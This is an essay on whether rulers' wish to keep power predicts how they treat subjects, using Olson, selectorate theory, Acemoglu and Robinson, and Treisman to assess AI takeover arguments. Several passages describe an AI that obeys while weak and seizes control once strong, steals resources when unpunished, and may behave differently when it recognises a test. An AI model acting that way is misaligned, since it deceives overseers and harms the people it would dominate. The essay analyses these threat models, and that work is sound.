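# Whether the desire to keep power predicts how rulers treat the ruled, and what that says about advanced AI

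## The claim that the powerful keep their power, and what it is used to predict

Political writers have claimed for centuries that people who hold power try to keep it. Some forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now rely on the same claim. They reason that a system far more capable than people would gain power over them, keep it as rulers do, and then treat humanity the way the strong have often treated the weak.

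The record of human rulers bears on both what AI systems would do if they held power and what people would do if they held power through AI, for instance in a government whose soldiers and workers were mostly machines. Those people would have human desires, which an AI system may or may not share.

Here, an actor is *dominant* if it can impose its decisions on others who cannot impose theirs in return, and those others are the *subordinate population*. Landlords are dominant over their serfs, and a superintelligence (a system whose abilities far exceed those of the best humans) would be dominant over humanity.

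### The inference in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. An actor wants power, or wants to survive.
2. It gains the upper hand.
3. It will not give the upper hand up.
4. Therefore it will exploit, neglect or kill the weaker party.

PauseAI, a campaign group, makes a version of the case in *AI takeover*, with similar steps: a superintelligence that acts on its own will probably exist, some copy of it will attempt a takeover, the attempt will probably succeed, the takeover will be permanent, and it will probably be bad for most humans. The group deserves credit for stating bad treatment as a separate claim, since other writers often include it in the word "takeover" without saying so. *Precedents for the unprecedented*, an essay that looks to history for lessons about superintelligence, holds that the stronger party often dictates the future while the weaker one loses its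 agency. That claim is about who decides, and people without any say may starve or may live comfortably, as many pets do.

Each link in the chain can break while the others hold.

An actor may not want power at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces the wish to dominate to natural selection, which gave organisms that had to compete for resources a drive to take as much as they could and keep rivals away from it. The paper argues that developers select AI systems for usefulness, so nothing in that process would produce such a drive. This does not seem to rule out power seeking, because a system with no urge to dominate can still find power useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extra resources or continued operation may help it complete a task. Whether they do depends on the system and the constraints on it. Even when they do, an AI system might do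 better by not trying to take over the world, which *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* treats as a choice with trade-offs.

Wanting power is also not enough to get it, and most people who would like to run a country never do. *AI can win a conflict against us* describes an AI system that would be better able to achieve its aims if it controlled the world. Without any change in those aims, it might obey while it was weak, trade when it was at rough parity with humans, and try to seize control once it had a large enough advantage. People can also gain power without seeking it, which is roughly what the sociologist Robert Michels thought had happened in Europe's socialist parties.

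A dominant actor may also make a *concession*, which is a transfer of goods, rights or power to a subordinate population. The best-known kind is franchise extension, which gives the vote to people who did not have it. A concession does not prove that the actor has stopped wanting power, since it may give up some power to keep the rest.

An actor may also keep all its power without harming anyone. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to say that this disempowers them. Bales also separates *power-to*, the capacity to get things done, from domination, his term for illegitimate power over others. A wide range of goals gives a system reason to seek power-to,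 which a researcher who cures cancer gains without taking it from anyone. Only domination has a loser by definition. Bales therefore rejects the argument that AI systems will gain power, that one party's power is another's loss, and that humans will lose theirs, because it switches between the two meanings of "power". Showing that AI systems which seek power-to will also seek domination takes further premises, for instance that force works better than trade as a way to obtain human labour or to stop humans from interfering.

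A weaker party can also be harmed without anyone wanting power over it. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an optimistic essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals diverge from those of its makers, still acknowledges that humans have badly damaged rainforest species to which they were merely indifferent. Even if someone proved that AI systems lack the urge to dominate, that would rule out only one motive for harm, and harm would still be possible.

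### Power as an end and power as a means

A desire for power is *final* if someone wants power for its own sake, and *instrumental* if they want it because it helps them reach some other goal. In "Of the Difference of Manners", chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes attributed to people in general a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He explained this desire mainly by insecurity, which makes it instrumental, though the phrase is easy to read as describing a final desire. A man might be content with moderate power, but he cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well that he already has unless he acquires more.

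Hobbes then turned to kings, whose power is greatest. They work to secure it by laws at home and wars abroad, and once it is secure they desire something else. Some want fame from new conquest, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and others want admiration. Subjects fare very differently under these kings. Later in *Leviathan*, Hobbes gave a more violent picture, in which men who want the same thing "endeavor to destroy or subdue one another", mostly to preserve themselves and sometimes only for the pleasure of it. He derived this from men's equality of ability, so it describes rivals and applies poorly to a secure ruler whose subjects cannot threaten him.

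The usual claim about AI is that it would seek power as a means to its goals. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue the same means, including survival and power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) explicitly describes this as keeping options open, not as robots wanting to dominate people.

The distinction affects when we should expect a ruler to give up power. A ruler who wants power for the sake of safety or wealth should give up some of it when doing so brings more safety or wealth. A ruler who wants power for its own sake has much less reason to do this. Neither desire determines how the ruler treats people, since someone can love ruling and still rule mildly.

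Michels gave the claim about the powerful its best-known modern form, the "iron law of oligarchy", in a study of political parties that he wrote in 1910–11. His main case was the German Social Democrats, a mass party that professed equality. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from the study, states the law as "Who says organization, says oligarchy" and derives it from practical constraints. Ten thousand members cannot meet and deliberate, so they elect delegates. The delegates' work grows harder and requires a knowledge of taxation, foreign policy and parliamentary procedure that members with ordinary jobs have no time to acquire. After some years nobody can replace the delegates at short notice, and an elected office becomes in practice an office for life.

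Michels allowed that leaders change psychologically while in office, but he named their technical indispensability as the principal cause of their entrenchment. On his account, then, leaders who started with no special appetite for power would still become entrenched, though they may develop that appetite later. According to *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, the party organisation, once a means to revolution, became an end in itself for the small elite at the top.

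Some of Michels's own evidence fits poorly with pessimistic predictions based on his work. His leaders constantly make concessions. They offer to resign, to remind the members that nobody else can do the job, and they share power with newcomers when that will weaken a challenge. The members don't obviously suffer, either. The leaders censor their critics and fix the choice of congress delegates, yet Michels credited the personal influence of the old parliamentary chiefs with much of what the workers had won in social legislation. The iron law is about who rules, and very little follows from it about how the ruled fare. It is probably too strong even as a claim about who rules. Jacobin grants at least that professional functionaries tend to take over large parties, but that is a much weaker claim than Michels's law.

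### Conceding, exploiting, neglecting, killing

Predictions about how the powerful will treat the weak tend not to distinguish between four outcomes. The powerful can make concessions to the weak. They can exploit them, taking labour or goods by force or threat. They can take what they want and neglect them, leaving them to manage with whatever remains, or they can kill them.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another. Exploitation requires living people who have something worth taking, so a ruler's greed for the harvest is a reason to expect heavy taxes. It is also a reason not to expect a massacre, unless the ruler values the land more than the work of the people on it. Neglect requires neither ill will nor profit, only a ruler who plans without considering the population.

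Conceding also differs from the others because it concerns whether power changes hands rather than how its holder behaves in the meantime. A government can give the vote to one group while massacring another. It can also concede nothing for decades and still govern tolerably, which the inference doesn't allow for.

Bales makes similar distinctions about AI. He distinguishes between domination, extinction, *incapacitation* (people lose the capacity to build decent daily lives) and *disenfranchisement* (humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation). In one of his scenarios, humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy for a civilisation of their own. Humanity would then have a flourishing society at home but almost no say in the broad course of events.

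The optimistic essay on AGI also widens the list, with cases from nature. Ethiopian wolves leave young gelada monkeys alone, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and people ignore plankton. The essay concludes that catastrophe is rare when the strong meet the weak, and that AGI is unlikely to be an exception. The examples show that the powerful can cooperate with the weak, avoid them or ignore them. How often they do so is much weaker evidence about AGI, because humans mostly leave plankton alone when they have no reason to bother them, and the dispute is about whether an AI system would want what humans have.

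### Why a shared desire cannot explain different conduct

Suppose nearly all rulers want to stay in power. Some have given their subjects the vote and others have massacred them, so the desire to stay in power cannot explain the difference.

A line of probability makes this exact. Write *D* for the desire to stay in power, and compare the odds of massacre against enfranchisement for a ruler who has it:

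P(massacre | *D*) / P(enfranchise | *D*) = [P(*D* | massacre) / P(*D* | enfranchise)] × [P(massacre) / P(enfranchise)]

The last term is the odds for rulers in general. The middle term is the factor by which those odds change when we learn that a ruler wants to stay in power. If, to use invented figures, 98 in 100 of the massacring rulers wanted to stay in power and 95 in 100 of the enfranchising ones did, the middle term is 98/95, or about 1.03, so learning of the desire shifts the odds by about three per cent.

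The desire to rule can still matter. Oxygen cannot explain why one house burned and its neighbour did not, since both had it, but neither would burn without it. The desire may likewise give a ruler a reason to do whatever the situation rewards, which may be a reform bill in one country and a purge in another. Even if rulers have usually treated their subjects badly, that average reflects the circumstances human rulers have faced. An AI system, or a person with an army of them, could face quite different ones, so the average may not predict how either would behave.

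So either the desire varies after all, or the circumstances must do the explaining.

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) applies the second possibility to AI. Thompson begins with Montesquieu's remark that "every man invested with power is apt to abuse it" and then considers a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. It gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade, and least from theft followed by punishment. Humans will punish a theft if doing so leaves them better off than accepting the loss. The system's wants stay the same throughout, but it trades when it foresees punishment and steals when punishing it would leave humans worse off.

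Thompson next removes the threat of punishment and finds three other possible sources of restraint. People may be able to move to a rival system, a patient system may leave them enough to go on producing, or they may refuse to produce beyond subsistence unless the system pays in advance. The worst result can occur only if people can neither credibly punish the system nor leave it, and the system cares only about the near future. The analysis is theoretical, and all three substitutes for punishment assume that people make something the system wants. A system that could supply itself using fewer resources would have no such reason for restraint.

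The other possibility is that the desire for power varies, in strength or in kind, and that the variation matters. It varies among people at large, but may vary much less among rulers, since those who do not want power seldom fight their way to it. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* similarly argues that people differ enormously in kindness, and that those willing to seize control are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. If that is right, forecasts of what people would do with AI-backed power should consider which people would get it. History is even less useful for forecasting what AI systems would do, because if every ruler wanted to rule, there is no comparison group to show how a dominant actor without that desire would behave.

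### What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

In a formal model, a theorist writes down what a ruler wants and works out what the ruler does as circumstances change. Formal models are the cleanest test of whether the desire to stay in power implies harsh rule by itself, because one consistent model in which that desire leads to mild rule refutes the implication. But a theorist can't learn from a model alone how often its assumptions hold in the world.

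Finding out which conditions go with concessions and which with killing requires statistical comparisons of many countries over many years. Researchers can seldom measure what the rulers wanted, and rulers do not come by their circumstances at random, so a correlation may have several explanations. Past rulers also depended, to some degree, on human soldiers, officials and workers, so any prediction about what happens when that dependence disappears is an extrapolation, whatever statistical technique researchers use.

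Case histories can help establish why rulers acted and in what order events happened. Letters, budgets and minutes can show whether a ruling group gave way because it was afraid, had changed its mind or had found a better use for its money. But there are few cases, and writers can choose the ones that support their argument.

Psychologists can measure how much each person wants power, which historians mostly cannot do. They can also assign power at random, so that who gets it does not depend on who sought it. But their experiments involve far less power than ruling a country does. A participant might control another volunteer's pay for an afternoon, with an experimenter in the building.

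Experiments on AI agents have the advantage of studying AI directly. A researcher can run the same scenario hundreds of times and change one detail, such as whether the agent is threatened with shutdown. But the agent's power is usually simulated, the agent may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a newer model may not behave like the one tested. These experiments also have little bearing on what people would do with AI at their command. The evidence on human rulers is still the more direct guide to that question, although it has gaps.

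## Formal models of rulers who want only to stay in power

Economists and political scientists who model government usually assume that rulers are self-interested. The ruler in such a model neither cares about the population nor hates it. Modelers vary only her circumstances, such as how long she expects to stay in power or how many supporters she has to keep happy.

Some of these rulers want power at least partly for the sake of money. One wants tax revenue, another wants office plus whatever money is left over, and a third (a rich elite rather than a single person) wants to keep its income. Each would lose these things by losing power, so each tries hard to keep it.

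### Bandits who settle down

In the 1920s the Chinese warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily and pocketed much of the money. He also used his army to suppress bandits, including White Wolf's large roving band. Most people there apparently much preferred him to the bandits. The economist Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, asked why people would prefer a thief who stayed to one who moved on.

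Mancur Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next bandit would take it. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out will want to collect again next year. If he takes everything, people will stop producing, so he takes only a share, as a tax.

Some invented numbers show how large the share would be. Suppose that people produce less the more they lose, so that output at a tax rate of *t* is 100(1 − *t*). The bandit's revenue is then:

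revenue = *t* × 100(1 − *t*)

The settled bandit collects nothing at a tax rate of zero, and nothing at 100 per cent because nobody works. His revenue peaks at 50 per cent, when output is 50 and he and his subjects get 25 each. A raider who arrives unannounced after an untaxed harvest can take all 100, but only once, and by the fifth year the settled bandit has taken more. The two men differ in how long they expect to stay, not in kindness. If the raider expected to stay and the settled bandit expected to leave, the raider would take the smaller share.

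Olson's settled bandit does his subjects some good. He forbids others to murder or maim them, because that would reduce the output he can tax. He also pays for public goods, such as roads and public order, which benefit everyone, as long as they bring him more revenue than they cost. At a tax rate of 50 per cent he collects half of any increase in output, so he will spend a dollar only if it raises output by at least two. His subjects would like him to keep spending until an extra dollar raised output by just one, so he provides fewer public goods than they would choose.

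The bandit acts from self-interest and collects as much as he can, as Olson thought the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain had done. Even a ruler with enough palaces can always spend more on armies, prestige and new territory.

A selfish majority would behave better, according to Olson, because it earns a living in the economy that it taxes. Suppose the majority earns a third of all market income and votes itself the tax revenue as well. In the example above, its total income is highest at a tax rate of 25 per cent. Output is then 75 instead of 50, and everyone else keeps 37.5, against about 17 under the autocrat. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved the general result that such a majority takes less for itself than an autocrat would, and that one with a large enough share of market income takes nothing at all. (Here, half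 is enough.)

How an autocrat treats his subjects also depends heavily on how long he expects to last. If a mill is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler who expects to last twenty years gains more by taxing it, and one who expects to last five gains more by seizing it. The ruler who expects to leave soon will also default on his debts and print money, since his successor will have to deal with the consequences. Olson concluded that an autocrat with no reason to care about future output is a roving bandit again, and that subjects have good reason to wish their king a long life.

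In Olson's model, rulers rob their subjects most thoroughly when they fear losing power, and let them keep their mills when they are sure of keeping it. This makes it harder to infer bad treatment from a ruler's grip on power.

Even a secure autocrat has trouble getting the most out of his subjects, because they will invest only if they trust him. He can promise never to seize their property, but they don't believe him because no court can stop him from breaking the promise later. Theorists call this a *commitment problem*. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property, and he admitted that his model was too optimistic in assuming that rulers look far ahead.

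Subjects' protection actually comes from *labour dependence*, meaning how far a dominant actor's wealth and strength depend on the work of the subordinate population. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers have little reason to keep slaves, since a captive cannot gather enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. The bandit likewise has no economic reason to protect anyone who is too old or ill to produce a surplus. Olson compared the autocrat to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but a rancher does this only until the cattle are worth more to him dead.

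### Ten supporters or five hundred

No real autocrat rules alone, as Olson's seems to. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) built a model around the people a leader needs. The *selectorate* is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the supporters within it whom the leader must keep satisfied to stay in office. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how large the winning coalition must be. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition a handful of generals and officials.

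Suppose a leader has a budget of 100. She can give it to her coalition as private goods (contracts, bribes, monopolies) or spend it on a public good worth 1 to everyone in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them 10 each, so they prefer the private goods. If she needs five hundred, she can give them only 0.2 each, so they prefer the public good, and everybody gets it. The switch comes at a coalition of one hundred, when each supporter's share falls to 1. The leader wants only to stay in power in both cases, so she chooses whichever option her supporters prefer.

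The full model is a contest that repeats forever. In each round, the leader names her coalition and proposes a mix of public and private goods, and a challenger does the same. The selectorate then chooses between them. The winner keeps whatever she doesn't spend, so she wants to spend just enough to stop her supporters from defecting.

How much a ruler must give her supporters to keep them loyal depends on how easily she could replace them. A supporter who helps a challenger into office may not get a place in his coalition. In the model, the chance of a place is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, the group from which the coalition is drawn. If the new ruler needs ten people and can choose among twenty, a defector has an even chance. If he can choose among a thousand, the chance is one in a hundred, and a general on a comfortable salary will probably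 stay loyal even if his salary falls. Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, but the rest of the country does badly under that arrangement.

An example in the paper comes from the political scientist Robert Bates, who studied farm policy in Africa. Many governments there set up marketing boards that bought crops at a fixed price, usually below the world price. This hurt all the farmers. The governments then offered cheap loans, fertilizer and seed, which they could steer to the farmers who supported them. Paying everyone the world price would have helped more people, but it would not have let governments choose whom to help.

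The farmers in this example suffer exploitation, and people outside a small coalition mostly suffer neglect. In the model, a ruler has no particular reason to massacre them. A large coalition protects outsiders less than the model implies, because the model assumes that public goods reach everyone. A government can build schools for one group and not for another. If its coalition includes most people of one race and nobody of another, it has no reason to serve the second.

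Testing the theory has been difficult. In a 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors claimed that coalition size accounts for most of the good effects that people attribute to democracy. To show this, they had to compare countries that had different coalition sizes but were otherwise equally democratic. They removed from their measure of democracy everything that coalition size could predict, and controlled only for the remainder. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that this technique biased the results. It counted anything the two measures had in common as an effect of coalition size, which they argued was equivalent to leaving democracy out of the analysis. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism of the technique, ran new tests without it, and reported that the theory still had strong support.

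It is also hard to measure which people a dictator needs to stay in power. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* doubts that the concepts of the winning coalition and the selectorate are much use in autocracies whose formal rules for replacing a leader are missing or meaningless. For example, it is hard to say who belongs to the selectorate of a colonel who seized power last year. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) has since built a measure from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions, and compared it with eight standard indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy.

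The arithmetic of the theory is hard to dispute, because each person's share of a bribe shrinks as more people split it. It is less clear that democracies govern better because of coalition size itself, rather than something that comes with a large coalition, such as a free press.

### Why an elite would give away the vote

A ruling elite gives up much more by extending the vote to the people it rules than by building them a road or a school. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) try to explain why an elite would extend the vote without a change in its motives. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that has no vote but can occasionally threaten a revolution. The threat is only occasional because it requires an unusual combination of events, some of which are listed in *Our Argument*, a chapter of their 2006 book: people have to organise and gain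 momentum, and the army has to be unable to stop them. Temporary crises such as harvest failures, depressions and lost wars make all this more likely.

In an example with invented numbers, the elite earns 60 a year and the poor earn 40. Everyone values next year's income at 0.9 of this year's (the *discount factor*), so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. As things stand, the poor's income is worth 400 and the elite's is worth 600. A revolution would destroy half of the country's income and give the poor the remaining 50 a year, worth 500, leaving the elite with nothing. In a year when the poor are able to revolt, they will do so unless the elite offers them something worth at least 500.

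The elite could offer money. Say that it can transfer at most 20 in any one year, because heavier taxes would do too much damage to the economy. The poor know that it will pay only when it is frightened. If *q* is the chance of a new threat in any later year, the offer is worth:

400 + 20 + 9 × 20*q* = 420 + 180*q*

The 9 is the value today of an income of 1 a year starting next year. The offer reaches 500 when *q* is about 0.44. If threats come more often than that, the poor can expect regular payments and don't need a revolution. If threats are rare, such as when *q* is 0.1, the offer is worth only 438 and the poor will refuse it.

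It follows that the population most often able to threaten its rulers gets money and never gets the vote. A population that can threaten them only once in a decade has to demand something that will last after the threat has passed, such as the vote.

The elite would willingly promise to pay 20 every year, whether or not they faced a threat. Those payments would be worth 600 to the poor, who would accept the promise if they believed it. But by next year the danger will probably have passed, and the elite will have no reason to pay. This is Olson's commitment problem again, except that here the ruler can lose everything because of it.

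Giving the poor the vote solves the problem because they can then set the taxes themselves. Suppose that this brings them 55 a year, worth 550. They accept because a revolution would bring them less. *Our Argument* quotes J. R. Stephens, one of the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in Victorian Britain. He called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question", meaning that it would get every working man a good coat, a roof and a dinner. A frightened government could have provided such things for a time, but only the vote would make them last.

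The elite could still try to take the vote back later, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this would be hard. Once people have the vote, they form parties and unions, which they will fight to keep, and the majority may gain more control over the army.

Franchise extension leaves the elite with 45 a year, worth 450, which is a poor exchange for 600 but much better than nothing. The elite has one more option, however, which is to send in the troops. If one bout of repression costs it *c*, and it expects to repress every later threat as well, then with *q* at 0.1 it keeps:

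600 − *c* − 9 × 0.1*c* = 600 − 1.9*c*

This is more than 450 as long as *c* is below about 79.

| What the elite does when a threat arises (*q* = 0.1) | What the poor get | What the elite gets |
|---|---|---|
| Offers 20 in years of threat | 500 (they refuse and revolt) | 0 |
| Gives the poor the vote | 550 | 450 |
| Represses, at a cost of 50 a time | 400 | 505 |
| Represses, at a cost of 100 a time | 400 | 410 |

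A cost of 79 is more than the elite earns in a year, so the elite would rather lose a whole year's income, and do so again whenever a threat came back, than share power permanently. In Acemoglu and Robinson's own version, the elite pays for an army every year instead of once per crisis. It prefers this whenever the army costs less than the taxes the elite would pay under democracy, which are 15 a year in the example.

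The elite is equally selfish in every row of the table, and only the price of soldiers changes. It would give the poor the vote only to prevent a revolution, so if soldiers can prevent one for less, it has no reason to concede. When repression costs nothing, the elite keeps its 600 and the poor keep their 400, no matter how angry the poor are or how often they threaten to revolt.

Repression usually has drawbacks for rulers. *Our Argument* mentions the destruction of lives and property, foreign sanctions like those South Africa faced in the 1980s, and the chance that repression will fail and the revolution will happen anyway.

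What an elite stands to lose also depends on what it owns. Turmoil hurts factory owners and merchants badly because they need people to turn up and cooperate. Landowners lose less from turmoil but have more to fear from voters, since land is easier to tax than capital and many landowners profit from forms of forced labour that suit farming better than industry. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore expected industrial elites to concede more readily than landed ones. This makes dependence on labour more complicated than it looked in Olson's model, because a planter who depends heavily on his workers may need only their obedience, which he can get by force.

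Greater inequality gives the poor more reason to revolt, but it also makes democracy more expensive for the elite. If the poor in the example already earned 50, a revolution would gain them nothing and the elite could ignore them. If they earned 10 and the elite earned 90, they would have far more reason to revolt, but a vote that raised their income to 55 would cost the elite 45 a year. The elite would then choose repression unless a bout of it cost more than about 237. Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that democracy is most likely to arise at middling levels of inequality.

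An elite will also give way more easily if it can limit what it gives up. Suppose the constitution protects the rich enough that the vote brings the poor 51 instead of 55. The elite then keeps 49, and will repress only if a bout costs less than about 58. The regime of Chile's dictator, General Pinochet, wrote a constitution that underrepresented the cities and preserved the army's veto, which, according to this model, made democracy easier for the regime to accept. But an elite can protect itself only so far, because if the vote is worth less than 50 a year to the poor, they may as well revolt.

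After they win, the poor have a commitment problem too. They would like to promise low taxes so that the rich don't overthrow democracy, but they will have no reason to keep that promise once the danger of a coup has passed. In the model, elites in very unequal countries therefore keep giving the vote in one crisis and taking it back in another. The obvious candidate for this pattern is Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912 and coups followed in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

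The result depends heavily on the limit of 20 on transfers. Without it, the elite in the example could buy off each threat by handing over about 53 of its 60, and it would prefer that to conceding the vote. The model also assumes that people who join a revolution gain from it personally, so nobody stays at home hoping that others will take the risks. Olson thought that most people do stay at home, because each would-be rebel bears the full danger and receives a tiny share of the benefit. In his view, this is why autocrats have survived while inflicting terrible suffering. If he was right, the elite would seldom fear revolution enough to make a concession.

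### When a small concession looks weak

An elite facing unrest might try a smaller reform than full democracy, such as giving the vote to the middle classes. *Democratization or Repression?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) explains why it might be afraid to do so.

The clearest case I know of one motive producing different conduct is a model of three elites that all want to keep their money and differ only in how well they can put down a revolution. A tough elite can do it at no cost, a flexible elite can do it at some cost, and a weak elite cannot do it at all. If the poor know which kind they face, the tough elite represses them, the flexible one makes a small concession, and the weak one gives everybody the vote. No revolution happens in any of the three cases.

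Usually, though, the poor have to guess whether the elite is weak. A weak elite wants to pass for a flexible one, because it loses less by a small concession than by full democracy, so a small concession gives the poor reason to suspect weakness. Suppose the poor would gain 10 from a successful revolution, lose 10 from a failed one, and gain 2 from the small concession. They will revolt if they think the chance that the elite is weak is above 60 per cent. A flexible elite that foresees this may abandon the small concession it would have preferred and either crack down or concede everything. If a weak elite makes the small concession anyway, the result can be revolution.

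Acemoglu and Robinson took the idea that concessions can signal weakness from Machiavelli, who advised rulers to crush people or pamper them, and from Tocqueville, who thought that Louis XVI had shown his weakness by calling the Estates-General (France's old representative assembly) in 1789. So a ruler may treat people harshly because they would take mildness as a sign of weakness, which has little to do with how much he wants power.

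### Sharing power without a revolt

Rulers can have selfish reasons to share power besides fear of revolution. In several other models, they share it deliberately to get something they want.

One possible reason is war. A ruler who faces a foreign invasion may need many ordinary people to fight and pay for the war, and they will do both more willingly if they have something to defend. He could promise to reward them after the victory, but by then he will no longer need them, so the vote is again the more believable offer. If conquest would cost the elite in the earlier example all of its 60 a year, it is better off giving up 15 to prevent it. *Our Argument* instead treats war as one of the crises that leave a government too weak to resist its own people, and cites Argentina's return to democracy after it lost the Falklands War. The two accounts lead to different predictions. If rulers concede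 because they need soldiers, they should do so in wars that take mass armies, even ones they are winning, but not in wars that a few specialists can fight.

Lizzeri and Persico proposed in 2004 that an elite may extend the vote to get better government for itself, even if it neither fears the poor nor cares about them. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) explains that most of the elite may want policies that politics within the elite cannot deliver, and if the excluded want them too, letting them vote is a way to get them. The arithmetic resembles that of the winning coalition. Suppose there are 20 voters and a budget of 100. A candidate can win by promising about 9 each to 11 voters and nothing to the other 9, so the average voter gets 5. A public good worth 6 to everyone would be better on average, but a candidate who offers it will lose to one who promises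 the money to 11 voters. With 200 voters, a bare majority would get only about 1 each, so the candidate who offers the public good wins. The original 20 may therefore vote to extend the franchise, even though this dilutes their own votes. Bidner and colleagues note that this seems to fit how the composition of public spending changed in early nineteenth-century Britain.

Competition within the elite can have a similar effect. In a model by Llavador and Oxoby, elite factions with different economic interests, such as landowners and industrialists, compete for control of the government. A faction may give workers the vote because it expects them to support it against the other faction, which depends on whose interests are closer to the workers' own. Neither faction has a reason to give workers the vote if they would oppose both. When the elite is divided, then, excluded people can gain the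 vote even if they are too weak to threaten anyone.

Olson also traced democracy to division among the powerful. Most people who overthrow an autocrat would like to replace him, so democracy is likely only where none of them can. After the English civil wars, no side was strong enough to subdue the others. The sides later united to remove the Stuart king, and in 1689 they settled for a parliament that included them all. Olson added that the rivals must live mixed together, because if each has its own region, the result may be several small autocracies.

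Bidner and colleagues go further and model a public with almost no power. Their autocrat fears a coup by insiders, and he cannot just pay them off because some benefits of being leader cannot be divided. An election gives every insider a chance at the top job without bloodshed. A leader who loses can ignore the result and stay in office, and voters can only refuse to re-elect him in future. That can be enough to make him leave, since he would otherwise face coups for as long as he ruled, with no elections to discourage them.

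This would explain why many countries hold real elections but lack other features of full democracy. Bidner and colleagues cite figures showing that 9 of the 47 countries of sub-Saharan Africa held competitive elections between 1985 and 1989. Between 1990 and 1994, 38 did, and 11 incumbents lost their posts through them, yet 37 of the 47 countries still fell short of full democracy. In such countries the powerful take turns in office, but the model gives no reason to expect that they treat anyone else better.

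Bidner and colleagues also criticise Acemoglu and Robinson for assuming that democratic institutions bind the people who create them, when those people may well have enough military power to ignore them. They also question the prediction that democracy will move income from rich to poor, because income inequality does not systematically fall after countries democratise.

### Whether real rulers calculate like this

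The models do not establish whether any real ruler reasons like this. *Our Argument* says that it leaves out a great deal and uses Occam's razor "rather brutally and heroically".

It accepts that some people value democracy for its own sake, but treats the economic consequences as more important. That ranking is a judgement about people that the mathematics cannot support.

Real rulers also know less than the rulers in these models. The British cabinet of 1831 could not have known the yearly chance of a revolutionary threat or the cost of putting one down. In the basic version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite knows both and always gives way in time, so revolutions never happen. Revolutions did happen in France and Russia, which suggests that some rulers badly misjudged their position.

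The reply that rulers behave as if they calculated, because those who don't soon lose power, is fairly persuasive for the selectorate theory. A leader who neglects the generals she depends on may lose power within a year. The reply is less persuasive for Olson's bandit, because a king who sets taxes far above the level that brings in the most revenue will be poorer but can stay on the throne for decades.

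What rulers said at the time is useful but not decisive evidence. Earl Grey, the prime minister who put the reform bill before the British Parliament in 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Our Argument* quotes this in support of the theory, and it fits well. But Grey was trying to persuade a parliament of property owners, and fear of revolution was a good argument for that audience whatever his own reasons were.

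The models are also hard to refute from single cases, because nobody directly observes how much an elite would lose by using repression. If the elite concedes, one can always say that it would have lost too much by repressing, and if it shoots the protesters, that it had little to lose by doing so. Only comparisons across many countries, with independent measures of the threats and of these losses, can test the models.

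Finally, the rulers in these models have no feelings about the people they rule. Olson's bandit would never kill a healthy taxpayer out of hatred or spare a useless one out of pity. Some real rulers have killed or driven out people whose work made those rulers richer. A model in which the ruler cares only about revenue can explain this only if he thought those people threatened his power or he made a mistake.

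## Statistical studies of when ruling groups gave up power

In the formal models, an elite gives up power when it calculates that it would lose more by keeping it. If real rulers behave this way, the historical record should show them conceding deliberately, for reasons like those in the models. In *Democracy by mistake*, the political scientist Treisman (2020) examined two centuries of democratizations to see how often this happened.

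He concluded that most of the rulers had not meant to give up power. They were trying to keep it and handled things badly.

### Five theories and 270 transitions

Researchers disagree about what counts as a democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions based on existing databases. Some count any large and fast rise on a scale of democracy, such as six points within three years on the 21-point scale of the Polity database. Others require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding free elections in which at least half of all men can vote. Together, the eight overlapping lists contained 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015. He discarded 46 that matched no democratic reform he could identify, which left 270. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2019), a working-paper version of the study, explains one such exclusion. A database dated Chilean democracy from 1909 because that was about when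 a majority of men could read, and so could meet the literacy test for voting, but no reform had taken place.

He summarized the events of each episode, drawing on more than 2,000 histories, memoirs, diplomatic cables and newspaper reports. He then rated whether each theory fitted the case and whether the ruler's mistakes had contributed, using a five-step scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes". His main figures count the cases given either of the top two ratings. They are ranges because the set of cases varies with the definition of democratization.

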